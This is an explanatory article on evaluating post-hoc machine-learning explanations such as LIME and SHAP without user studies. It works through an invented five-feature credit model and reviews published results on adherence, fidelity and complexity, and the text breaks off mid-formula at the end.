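# Measuring the quality of post-hoc explanations without users: adherence, complexity, fidelity and stability

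## Post-hoc explanations and the four things that are measured

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour that someone produces after training, without changing the model. Most explain a single prediction, such as why the model refused a loan or labelled a photograph a bird. They belong to the field of explainable AI, which grew because many of the most accurate models, such as deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees, compute their outputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading them. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read. *Explainability for Machine Learning Models* (Delaunay, 2024) says that people often use post-hoc explanations instead because a business cannot replace a model it depends on overnight, and an analyst may have no access to the model's internal workings.

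Because a separate procedure produces the explanation, the explanation can be wrong about the model. Many technical papers propose ways to detect such errors, and to grade explanations more generally, by computation alone.

### Types of explanation

Delaunay illustrates three types of explanation with one imaginary patient. A model scores the risk of obesity from 0 to 100 and classes anyone at 50 or below as non-obese. The patient is 18, monitors calories, eats little between meals, avoids high-calorie food and has no family history of obesity. The model gives this patient a score of 30. An attribution assigns numbers to input features to show their importance to the prediction. Here, the absence of family history contributes −6 and the light snacking −5. A rule states conditions under which the prediction holds, in this case that the patient is at most 20 and monitors calories. A counterfactual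 describes a similar input with a different outcome. If the same patient sometimes snacked and ate high-calorie food, the score would be 70.

Decision trees are similar to rules, since every path from the top of a tree to a prediction amounts to one rule. Delaunay's example is a loan tree that refuses applicants under 30 and accepts older ones who earn more than $2,500 a month. Other explanations consist of a single case, either a typical member of the predicted class (a prototype) or a near neighbour on which the model decides differently.

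Trees, rules and linear formulas often serve as surrogates, which are simple models fitted to imitate the original. A global surrogate imitates the original on all inputs. Fitting a local surrogate is usually easier because it only has to imitate the original in a neighbourhood, the set of inputs near the one being explained.

### A small credit model

An invented model with five yes/no features is small enough for every score to be worked out by hand. A lender records, as 1 for yes and 0 for no, whether an applicant has a high income (A), long employment (B) and no arrears (C), owns a home (D) and lives in a city (E). The model's score is

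f = 0.10 + 0.40·max(A, B) + 0.25·C + 0.10·D

The term max(A, B) equals 1 if the applicant has a high income, long employment, or both. City living is not in the formula. An applicant with all five features scores 0.85, and one with none scores 0.10.

The crudest way to explain the 0.85 is to remove one feature at a time, by setting it to 0, and record how far the score falls. Removing C lowers the score by 0.25, to 0.60, and removing D lowers it by 0.10, to 0.75. Removing E correctly leaves the score unchanged. But removing only A or only B doesn't change the score either, because the other keeps the maximum at 1. The attribution for (A, B, C, D, E) is therefore (0, 0, 0.25, 0.10, 0), which omits the contribution of the largest term in the formula.

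### LIME: fitting a line near one input

The two best-known attribution methods remove features in combination. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a linear surrogate around one input and needs only outputs from the original model.

LIME first samples many variants of the applicant's profile (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) by switching random features off. For a text it drops words, and for an image it greys out patches. It then queries the original model on every variant. The profile (1, 0, 1, 0, 1), which lacks long employment and a home, scores 0.75, and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) scores 0.45.

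Next, LIME weights the variants by their closeness to the original input, using

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where x is the input, z a variant, D a distance and σ a width that the user sets. With ordinary straight-line distance, D² in the credit model is just the number of features switched off. At σ = 1, then, a variant that lacks one feature has weight 0.37 and a variant that lacks two has weight 0.14.

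LIME then selects K features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. Finally, it fits a linear formula g on those K features by least squares, choosing the coefficients that minimise the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² over all variants. Those coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the whole procedure as minimising L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the surrogate's error in the neighbourhood and Ω is its complexity, such as the number of non-zero coefficients or the depth of a tree.

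The width σ matters a good deal. Suppose LIME used all 32 combinations of the five features once each, in place of a random sample, and kept all five features in the formula. C, D and E would then get 0.25, 0.10 and 0 at any width. A and B would each get close to 0.20 when σ is very large, about 0.11 at σ = 1, and close to 0 as σ shrinks. With a narrow width almost all the weight falls on the original profile and on variants that lack a single feature, so the fit reproduces one-at-a-time removal. (With random sampling the coefficients also vary from run to run, a problem of stability.)

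### SHAP: sharing out the score

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among the players who earned it together. Researchers had already applied them to predictive models before *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought six attribution methods under one definition, called SHAP. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payout is the model's output for the input minus its output when no feature is known. For the applicant, the payout is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75.

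Imagine adding the features one by one, in some order, and crediting each with the rise in the score at the moment it arrives. If A arrives before B, it earns 0.40. If it arrives after B, it earns nothing. Each happens in half of all possible orders, so A's average credit is 0.20, and by the same reasoning so is B's. C always earns 0.25, D always 0.10 and E always 0. The Shapley value is this average, and the general formula is

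φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up feature by feature, only this one meets three conditions together. Local accuracy requires the attributions and the starting value to sum to the model's output. Missingness requires an absent feature to have an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. One-at-a-time removal fails local accuracy in the credit model, since 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.10 is 0.45 and the score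 is 0.85. LIME can fail it too, since the very wide fit above has a constant term of 0.20 and therefore predicts 0.95 for the applicant instead of 0.85.

The formula doesn't specify how to treat an unknown feature. Lundberg and Lee use the model's expected output given the known features, which in practice usually means averaging over values from the training data. The credit model uses 0. The value that replaces a removed feature is its baseline value, and the choice of baseline can change the result.

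The number of sets S doubles with every added feature, so exact computation soon becomes impractical. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values by running LIME's regression with different weights. With five features, a variant that keeps one or four of them has weight 0.2, and a variant that keeps two or three has weight 0.067. The variants that keep all or none of the features get infinite weight, which forces the fitted formula to match the model exactly on both.

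| Feature | Role in the model | Shapley value | One-at-a-time removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, high income | earns 0.40, alone or with B | 0.20 | 0 |
| B, long employment | earns 0.40, alone or with A | 0.20 | 0 |
| C, no arrears | earns 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D, owns a home | earns 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| E, lives in a city | none | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Both attributions are calculated correctly. They differ because A and B can replace each other. One-at-a-time removal measures what this applicant would lose if a single feature were removed, while Shapley values give each feature a share of the whole gap. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that lists of importance numbers are generally ambiguous about what is being claimed about the model, and that tests that assume different claims can rank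 the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Their case study comes from real lending. In the United States, a creditor who refuses an applicant must send a notice with the "principal reasons", which must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually scored. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, with an approved reference profile instead of the zeros used in the credit model above.

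### Why anyone would leave people out

Explanations are for people, so the obvious way to evaluate them is to test them with people. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides evaluation into three kinds, and most later work follows this division. In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanations in their real work. For example, doctors use them while diagnosing patients, and the researcher checks whether the doctors catch more errors. Human-grounded evaluation also involves people but gives them a simpler task. Lay participants might see an input and an explanation, then predict the model's output. Functionally-grounded evaluation, or functional evaluation for short, involves no people and uses a formula as a proxy for quality.

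The plainest argument for functional evaluation is that it is easier to carry out than experiments with people, which take time, money and ethical approval. A formula can score thousands of explanations overnight and be reused later on a rival method. Human ratings are also less repeatable because they vary with the task and the participants' cultural background, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying VXAI*, their review of computed metrics.

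Researchers seldom test explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database, of which 128 (0.7%) had tested their explanations on people. That figure is probably too low, because they searched for human studies by looking for certain phrases in titles and abstracts. An earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, covered 300 papers from leading conferences and found user evaluations in one in five.

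A better argument than cost for measuring explanations without users is that a person who looks at a strange explanation cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate this with heatmaps, pictures that mark the regions an attribution ranks highest, for a photograph that a model has labelled a bird. If the marked region looks irrelevant, the model may rely on it, or the model may be sound and the heatmap wrong. If the heatmap marks the bird, it could come from a sound model and a correct explanation, or from a flawed model and an explanation that hides the flaw.

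Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation for one post ranked the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re" highly, though they have nothing to do with either subject. Such words were useful predictors in the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, 99% of which belonged to the atheism class. A panel of judges might well have marked the explanation down, even though the fault lay in the data and the model. Delaunay rightly concludes that an explanation should not be penalized for reporting a model's nonsensical behavior. Deleting "Posting" and querying the classifier again is a better check than asking whether the word looks reasonable.

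A computed score is still not a measure of understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that proxies are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, a condition that much of the later literature omits. A researcher who reports shorter explanations as an improvement assumes that someone has shown that shorter explanations help. Doshi-Velez and Kim did allow exceptions, such as methods at an early stage of development and cases where an experiment on people would be unethical.

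### The four measures

Adherence is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the original model's. Complexity is the size or spread of an explanation, measured in units that suit its type. From here on, fidelity means whether the features an explanation names drive the model's output, which a tester checks by removing them. Stability is how little the explanation changes when someone reruns the method, alters the input slightly or retrains the model.

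| Measure | What the tester compares | What the tester needs | What a good score looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | The surrogate's outputs with the model's, on the same inputs | A surrogate, the model's outputs and a set of test inputs | Error near 0, or agreement near 100% |
| Complexity | One explanation's size with another's | Only the explanation: its features, conditions or tree depth | A small number |
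| Fidelity | The model's output before and after removal of the named features | The explanation, the model and a baseline value for removed features | A large change for features ranked high, little or none for those ranked low |
| Stability | Two or more explanations of the same or nearly the same case | The explanation method and repeated runs; for retraining, also the training data | Nearly identical explanations |

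Adherence and fidelity are easy to confuse, but the credit model shows how they differ. Suppose that in the lender's records everyone with a high income (A) also has long employment (B), and vice versa. A surrogate that uses only A and one that uses only B would then match the model's outputs equally well on those records, so they would tie on adherence. Neither would show that either feature alone is enough. To discover that, a tester has to remove A and B, separately and together, and see how the model's score changes.

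### The same words for different tests

The definitions above follow Delaunay, who separates adherence from fidelity and notes that people sometimes confuse them. He uses "fidelity" to mean adherence himself a few pages earlier, in his opening chapter, where he worries that simple global surrogates may "lack fidelity to the complex model".

The wider literature is much less consistent. *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) identified twenty evaluation criteria and six dimensions of quality, even though it covered only functional evaluation on tabular data. Different papers also give the same name to different tests.

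Papers from 2026 still define fidelity differently. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) defines it as the agreement between a surrogate's predictions and the model's. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) defines it as the effect of deleting database columns on the model's predictions. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) defines it as how closely the sum of the SHAP values matches the model's output. Exact Shapley values match the output by construction, so a high score on this measure shows only that the values were approximated well.

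Stability also has more than one meaning. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses the word for the similarity of explanations across LIME's random samples, and has a separate score, "regularity", for whether neighbouring inputs get similar explanations. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods* calls that second property stability. Readers therefore need the formula to interpret a fidelity of 0.95 or a stability of 0.8.

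Dembinsky and colleagues assessed 866 papers in full and kept 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one. These contained more than 400 metrics, which they merged into 41 groups by method. Eighteen of the groups are meant to directly measure what they call fidelity, which broadly covers how well an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. Only two are meant to directly measure consistency across repeated runs. The papers are also spread unevenly across the groups. The group of metrics that perturb the input under the explanation's guidance draws on 75 papers and the group that measures an explanation's size draws on 51, while eight groups draw on one paper each. Few of the metrics come with a threshold for what counts as good.

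Delaunay divides the criteria differently, into those for surrogates and those for instances. Adherence, fidelity, stability and simplicity belong to the first group, which also covers attributions and rules. Counterfactuals belong to the second. A counterfactual is itself an input, so a tester can run the model on it and check whether the prediction changes, which Delaunay calls validity. His other criteria for counterfactuals include closeness to the original input, realism, and whether the person could act on the suggested change (a loan applicant cannot become younger, for example). Complexity is the easiest of the surrogate criteria to apply to counterfactuals, where it is the number of features altered.

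## Adherence of a surrogate to the model

A surrogate can explain a model only to the extent that it behaves like the model. To measure this, a tester chooses a neighbourhood of inputs, runs the model and the surrogate on the same inputs from it, and compares the outputs. The comparison does not use the right answers, such as whether an applicant repaid the loan. Ideally, the tester uses inputs that the surrogate was not fitted to. Delaunay, for instance, fits his surrogates to 70% of the inputs he generates and scores them on the other 30%.

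### Scores for numbers, classes and rules

When the outputs are numbers, the usual score is R², the coefficient of determination. Its weighted form is

R² = 1 − [ Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² ] / [ Σ π(z)·(f(z) − f̄)² ]

where f is the model, g the surrogate, π(z) the weight of input z (as in LIME) and f̄ the weighted average of the model's outputs. With equal weights this is the ordinary R². The top sum is the surrogate's error and the bottom sum is the variation in the model's output. A perfect copy scores 1, a constant guess at the average scores 0, and anything worse than that guess scores below 0.

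In the credit model, the very wide LIME fit from the previous section amounts to least squares on all 32 possible inputs with equal weight. It has the formula

g = 0.20 + 0.20·A + 0.20·B + 0.25·C + 0.10·D

and a coefficient of zero for E. This surrogate is wrong by exactly 0.10 on every input. It is too high when an applicant has both high income and long employment or neither, and too low when the applicant has just one of them. The mean squared error is therefore 0.010. The variance of the model's output is 0.048, so R² is about 0.79.

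R² can be unreliable in small neighbourhoods because its denominator measures how much the model's output varies. If a tester varied only city living, the model would give 0.85 every time, so the denominator would be zero and R² would be undefined, even for a surrogate that matched the model exactly. When the output barely varies, small errors can produce a very low R².

When the outputs are classes, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of inputs that the surrogate and the model put in the same class. Suppose the lender approves scores of 0.48 or more. Using the model, it approves the 24 input combinations with high income or long employment. Using the linear surrogate, it approves 20 of those 24 and two of the other eight. The surrogate therefore matches the model on 26 of the 32 combinations, an accuracy of 81%.

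Accuracy can look good when one class is rare and the surrogate ignores it, so many testers use F1 instead:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of inputs that both the model and the surrogate assign to the class of interest, FP the number that only the surrogate assigns to it, and FN the number that only the model assigns to it. The same surrogate has an F1 score of 40/46, or 0.87, for approvals and 12/18, or 0.67, for refusals, so an F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing which class it refers to.

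Rules need two scores, because a rule makes no prediction for inputs that fail its conditions. Coverage is the share of all inputs that meet the conditions. Precision is the share of those covered inputs for which the model predicts the same class as the rule. Anchors, a rule method published in 2018, looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold τ. In the credit model, the rule "high income, therefore approve" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5. The rule "no arrears, therefore approve" has the same coverage but a precision of only 0.75.

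Delaunay sets τ at 0.95 and notes that Anchors returns a rule even when none reaches this threshold, so a reader needs to know the precision the rule achieved. More than one rule can also have perfect precision and coverage. "Long employment, therefore approve" has the same scores as the rule about income, and neither rule mentions the other's feature.

### The choice of neighbourhood

All of these scores depend on which inputs the tester uses. The table below compares three linear surrogates for the credit model. The first is the one above. The second uses all 32 inputs but weights them by closeness to the applicant with all five features, with LIME's width σ = 1. The third uses only that applicant and the five inputs that lack exactly one feature.

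| Inputs used for the fit | Coefficient of A and of B | R² on those inputs | R² on all 32, equally weighted | Prediction for the applicant (model: 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32, equal weights | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| All 32, weighted at σ = 1 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| The applicant and five neighbours | 0 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The surrogate with the perfect score gives no weight to income or employment. Its score is uninformative because it has six adjustable numbers (five coefficients and a constant) and the neighbourhood contains only six inputs, so it would have fitted any model's outputs on those inputs perfectly.

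On the ten new inputs that lack two features, the narrow surrogate's R² falls to 0.09. It matches the model exactly on nine of them, but on the tenth, which lacks both high income and long employment, it predicts 0.85 while the model gives 0.45.

No rule determines the correct width of the neighbourhood. In a wide neighbourhood, one formula has to imitate the model at points that have little to do with the applicant, while a narrow neighbourhood may contain almost no variation to explain. OptiLIME, a variant of LIME, searches for a width that balances adherence against stability.

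Testers also disagree about where to centre the neighbourhood. LIME centres it on the input. Delaunay prefers an earlier method called Local Surrogate, which centres it on the closest input that the model classifies differently. This guarantees the sample contains both classes. If it contained only one, a surrogate that always predicted that class would score 100% for accuracy.

### Agreement around the input and at the input

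The widest surrogate in the table matches the model fairly well overall but is off by 0.10 for the applicant it is supposed to explain. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi, 2021) introduced LEAF, a software framework that scores these two kinds of agreement separately.

LEAF's "local fidelity" is adherence over a neighbourhood. The software adds random noise to the input's features, scaled to each feature's spread in the training data, and calculates F1 between the model's classes and the surrogate's on the resulting inputs. "Local concordance" is agreement at the single explained input x:

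local concordance = max(0, 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|)

The surrogate may use only the K features that the user will see. In SHAP, a full set of Shapley values adds up to the model's output, so the concordance is 1 when all features are included, but few people want to read thirty numbers. In the credit model, the three largest Shapley values (C, A and B) and the starting value of 0.10 sum to 0.75, and the concordance drops to 0.90.

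In an example from Amparore and colleagues, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) uses ten features to predict whether someone is a frequent user of caffeine, and gives one person a score of 0.72. LIME and SHAP explain this prediction with different sets of four features. SHAP has the higher average local concordance (0.949, against 0.78 for LIME) but the lower local fidelity (0.375, against 0.762 for LIME).

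Neither pair of numbers can fairly rank LIME and SHAP, because each metric favours one of them. Local fidelity favours LIME because it measures the error over a neighbourhood, which LIME minimises when fitting its formula, a bias that Amparore and colleagues acknowledge. SHAP fits no neighbourhood and instead compares the input with background values. Concordance favours SHAP because Shapley values match the output at x by design until someone trims the list.

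LEAF also checks agreement at the decision boundary, with a score called prescriptivity. It uses the surrogate to find a nearby input where the predicted class should flip, then runs the model on that input. In the caffeine example, SHAP did better than LIME on prescriptivity, despite SHAP's poor local fidelity. In another example, a model gave a fictional 49-year-old smoker a heart-risk score of 0.81. LEAF used the surrogate to find changes to three features, including a drop in systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, that lowered the model's score to about 0.49, just below the boundary of 0.5. Amparore and colleagues chose this patient because prescriptivity was high, and warn that it often isn't. They also warn against interpreting the changes causally, since changes that flip a prediction may not improve the patient's heart health.

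White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, had already based their measure of adherence on distances to the boundary. Their system, CLEAR, finds the smallest changes to an input that flip the model's decision, and uses these changes both to fit its regressions and to score them. On that measure, its regressions were on average more than 40% better than LIME's in five case studies. The comparison is biased towards CLEAR, as LEAF is towards LIME, because CLEAR uses the boundary distances during fitting and LIME does not.

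A more worrying result from LEAF is that surrogates imitate some models very poorly. Amparore and colleagues tried six kinds of classifier on the caffeine data. Surrogates for a small neural network and a support vector machine (which separates classes with a curved boundary) had very low local fidelity whether LIME or SHAP produced them, and allowing more features barely helped. These were also the two most accurate classifiers on that data set, at 90% and 93%, while the plain linear classifier, which needs no explanation, reached only 58%.

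### Matching the surrogate to the model

One response to low adherence is to use a more flexible surrogate. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* keeps LIME's sampling and weighting but replaces the linear formula with a neural decision tree. The method first fits a decision tree to the weighted samples. It then converts the tree into a small neural network, in which each yes/no split becomes a gradual transition, and adjusts all the splits together to reduce the weighted squared error. The explained model was a neural network with four hidden layers, and adherence was measured by R² on inputs sampled around each test case.

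| Data set | Linear surrogate | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree scores highest on seven of the eight data sets, and the linear formula scores highest on Ames Housing. On three data sets, ordinary linear LIME reproduced less than a third of the variation in the network's output near the explained input, which a user could not tell from a list of feature weights alone.

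A tree with gradual splits is more flexible than a short list of weights, so it can be expected to fit the model better, but it is also harder to read. Some of the gain in adherence comes from allowing a more complicated explanation.

Another response is to check in advance whether a linear surrogate is suitable. Delaunay, Luis Galárraga and Christine Largouët do this with APE (Adapted Post-hoc Explanations), a method introduced in *When Should We Use Linear Explanations?* (2022). Delaunay's thesis extends it to text. Besides low adherence, they worry that two linear surrogates can both fit well and still contradict each other. In an example with two interleaved half-moons of data, the inputs of the other class closest to the explained point fall into three clusters. A surrogate centred on one cluster gives the first feature a weight of 0.79, and one centred on another gives it −0.53.

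APE searches outward from the input until it finds the closest counterfactual, then samples inputs around that counterfactual, in a region wide enough to include the original input. It checks whether the sampled inputs of each class form a single cluster. It also uses the share of inputs whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class to check whether a straight boundary could separate the classes. If both checks succeed, APE fits a linear surrogate and enlarges the region while adherence remains high. Otherwise, it returns an Anchors rule or a decision tree at most three levels deep, with one counterfactual for each cluster.

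Delaunay tested the method on twelve tabular data sets and five types of classifier, with 100 inputs for each combination. Linear surrogates were on average 0.124 more accurate in cases that APE had classified as suitable for them than in cases it had classified as unsuitable. For gradient boosting (an ensemble of small trees) on a synthetic data set of circles, for example, accuracy was 0.945 in the suitable cases and 0.723 in the unsuitable ones.

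Some cases don't fit the average. On census data from the Adult data set, approved surrogates agreed with an ensemble of three classifiers on only 33% of inputs, so approval doesn't guarantee a usable explanation. On a mortality data set, APE rejected a linear surrogate for all 100 inputs to a neural network, yet linear surrogates matched that network perfectly. Delaunay explains that surrogates can score high after a rejection because a single line can sometimes separate several clusters. APE still selects a rule there, since several clusters mean several ways to change the prediction. On text, the differences were smaller, and some were reversed. For the language model BERT on news articles, approved surrogates scored 0.925 and rejected ones 0.965.

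Delaunay also reports that choosing between linear and rule-based surrogates case by case raised accuracy by 0.21 on average compared with always using LIME or Local Surrogate. But he scored each surrogate within the region on which it was trained, and the methods use different regions, so part of the gain could come from easier regions, as it did for the narrow surrogate in the credit model.

### High adherence with the wrong features

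Fidelity measures whether a surrogate names the features that the model really uses. Delaunay writes that users can rely only on adherence when the model is a true black box, but this goes too far. His own experiments on text classifiers test fidelity without access to the model's inner workings, by deleting the words that an explanation ranks highest and recording the change in the prediction.

For tabular data, he used models whose important features he knew. He set a random half of the features to zero before training so that the model could not learn from them. He then compared the surrogate's ranking of features with the model's own, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Across seven data sets and four types of model, the correlation was close to 1 where APE had classified a linear surrogate as suitable, and lower where it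 had classified one as unsuitable. Adherence and fidelity therefore rose together in these experiments.

The reference rankings vary in quality. For logistic regression they come directly from the coefficients, and for a single decision tree from the path the input follows. For random forests and gradient boosting, Delaunay used an importance score that summarises the whole model, which may not describe an individual prediction.

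Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early test of this kind when they introduced LIME. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, and limited each model to at most ten features for any one prediction. LIME recovered over 90% of the features that the models used. Two rival methods did less well. One of them, called Parzen, had low recall overall. The other, a greedy method that changed one feature at a time, was about level with Parzen on logistic regression but substantially worse on the trees, where a single change often has no effect. (The credit model's income and employment features defeat one-at-a-time removal in the same way.)

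That 90% result is weaker evidence than it seems. The score is recall, the share of the right features that appear in the explanation. It doesn't account for their weights, and the models were unusually sparse.

Later tests were less favourable. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* describes experiments in which Riccardo Guidotti compared explanations with the known workings of the models. He concluded that high adherence can be a misleading target. As the number of features grew, rule-based explainers failed to recover all the features in the true rules. Methods that assign importance scores also missed relevant features and gave wrong weights to some they found.

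A surrogate can use one feature in place of another that usually accompanies it, as with income and employment in the lender's records, without lowering its adherence on the test inputs. The more features there are, the more such substitutes are available. High adherence is therefore only modest evidence that the model uses the features the surrogate lists, though low adherence is still a good reason to reject the surrogate.

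### Describing the model or describing the data

People also use surrogates to learn about the world. A hospital that has trained an accurate network on patient records might fit a simple formula to the network and read it as a summary of what drives the disease. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) tests whether high adherence justifies reading a surrogate this way. For each data set, Eshbaugh compared a neural network, a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs, and a linear baseline fitted directly to the true answers. He calls the R² between surrogate and network the linearity score, λ.

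On artificial data generated from the curve y = x·sin(x), the network reached an R² of 0.98 against the true values, while both linear models scored about −0.01. The value of λ was also about −0.01, a clear sign that no straight line could describe this network.

On a data set of medical insurance costs, the surrogate reproduced the network's outputs with a λ of 0.92, which most people would regard as a good fit. Against the true costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, the baseline 0.78 and the surrogate only 0.67. One could not tell from the high λ that the surrogate predicted costs less accurately than the baseline, a formula that ignored the network.

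Part of this follows from arithmetic. Least squares makes the baseline the best linear fit to the true costs in the training data, so a linear formula fitted to anything else can at best equal it there. The size of the gap is more surprising. If all the figures came from exact fits on one data set, the gap of 0.11 would be the part of the network's error that a linear correction could have removed, out of a total error of only 0.13. That would be strange for a well-trained network, so the training of this network, or differences between training and test data, may explain some of the result. Eshbaugh writes that surrogates fell below a linear baseline in several cases, but among the results he reports with a baseline, only those for the insurance data combine a large shortfall with a high λ.

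A surrogate is supposed to describe the model, including its mistakes. Eshbaugh accepts this distinction between the model and the data, since he defines λ as a property of the network's learned function.

The insurance result remains a problem, however. The network beat the linear baseline because it had learned something that a linear formula could not express, and a linear surrogate has to leave that out. A λ of 0.92 means that the omitted part accounts for 8% of the variation in the network's output, but it doesn't measure how much that part matters. In the credit model, likewise, the missing 21% consists entirely of how income and employment replace each other, which is what an applicant who has one and wonders whether to acquire the other would want to know first.

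Eshbaugh's last experiment used California house prices. He trained a network on districts in the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it on that range and on the poorest and richest tenths. λ was about 0.65 in both the middle range and the richest tenth, but fell to 0.289 in the poorest tenth. Yet the surrogate's typical error against true prices was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range and 0.086 smaller in the richest tenth. The network had become unreliable on incomes outside its training range, and λ did not reflect this because it compares the surrogate only with the network.

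## Complexity measured for each type of explanation

The neural decision trees in the previous section matched their network better than linear formulas did, partly because they were more complicated. To judge whether the better match justifies the added complexity, a tester has to measure that complexity. Velmurugan and colleagues list complexity, compactness and parsimony as names for much the same criterion. The unit of measurement depends on the type of explanation.

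### Attributions

The simplest measure of an attribution's complexity is the number of features with non-zero importance. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) uses this count as its basic score. For the credit applicant with all five features, the count is four for the Shapley values and two for one-at-a-time removal. But methods that estimate importance from random samples rarely return an exact zero, so in practice a tester has to count the features above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, the count is three for the Shapley values and one for removal. With a threshold of 0.22, it is one for both.

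Entropy needs no threshold. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, first turn each feature's attribution φᵢ into a share of the total, ignoring signs, and then take the entropy of the shares:

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σⱼ |φⱼ|

complexity = −Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ)

The entropy, in nats, is 0 when one feature has all the importance and ln(d) when d features share it equally. For five equally important features, it is 1.61. Raising e to the entropy gives the number of equally important features that would have the same entropy.

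The Shapley values (0.20, 0.20, 0.25, 0.10, 0) have an entropy of about 1.34 nats, equivalent to 3.8 equally important features. The values from one-at-a-time removal (0, 0, 0.25, 0.10, 0) have an entropy of 0.60 nats, equivalent to 1.8 equally important features. Removal gives a simpler explanation only because it leaves out income and employment.

Averaging several explanations can reduce noise, but it can also raise entropy. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two attributions over two features, (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Each has an entropy of 0, while their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the maximum entropy of ln(2). They designed a search that moves from each explanation towards the average, one feature at a time, and only where the move lowers the entropy. The result never has higher entropy than the explanations it started from. However, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that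 entropy is convenient to compute but may not match how people think of complexity, so readers may not find the result simpler.

The Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality, is an alternative. With the absolute attributions sorted from the smallest, a₁, to the largest, a_d, its usual form is

G = 1 − 2·Σₖ [ aₖ / Σⱼ aⱼ ] · (d − k + 0.5) / d

A higher G means a simpler explanation. G is 0 when all features are equally important and 1 − 1/d when one feature has all the importance. The Shapley values score 0.32 and one-at-a-time removal scores 0.69, so one-at-a-time removal gives the simpler explanation, as it did with entropy.

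Unlike entropy, the Gini index rises when the data contain more irrelevant features. If the lender also recorded five facts that the model never used, the Gini index of the Shapley values would rise from 0.32 to 0.66, while their entropy would stay at 1.34. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. Their pictures of handwritten digits are mostly black, and one of their tables has about 120 mostly empty columns for 22 properties of mushrooms. Attributions on these data look sparse for almost any model, so they reported only differences between models trained on the same data.

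Their experiments compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs deliberately altered to mislead it. On the handwritten digits, adversarial training raised the Gini index by 0.06 and lowered accuracy by 0.8%, while a conventional penalty on large weights raised the index by less than 0.01. On tabular data about spam emails, with a plain logistic regression model, adversarial training raised the index by 0.17 and the weight penalty raised it by 0.15. Each comparison changed the model but kept the same explanation method. A sparser attribution can thus come from a model that relies on fewer features, so comparing explanation methods requires keeping the model fixed.

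Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also propose a count that takes account of the model's behaviour. Effective complexity is the smallest k for which

E[ ℓ(f(x), f(z)) ] < ε

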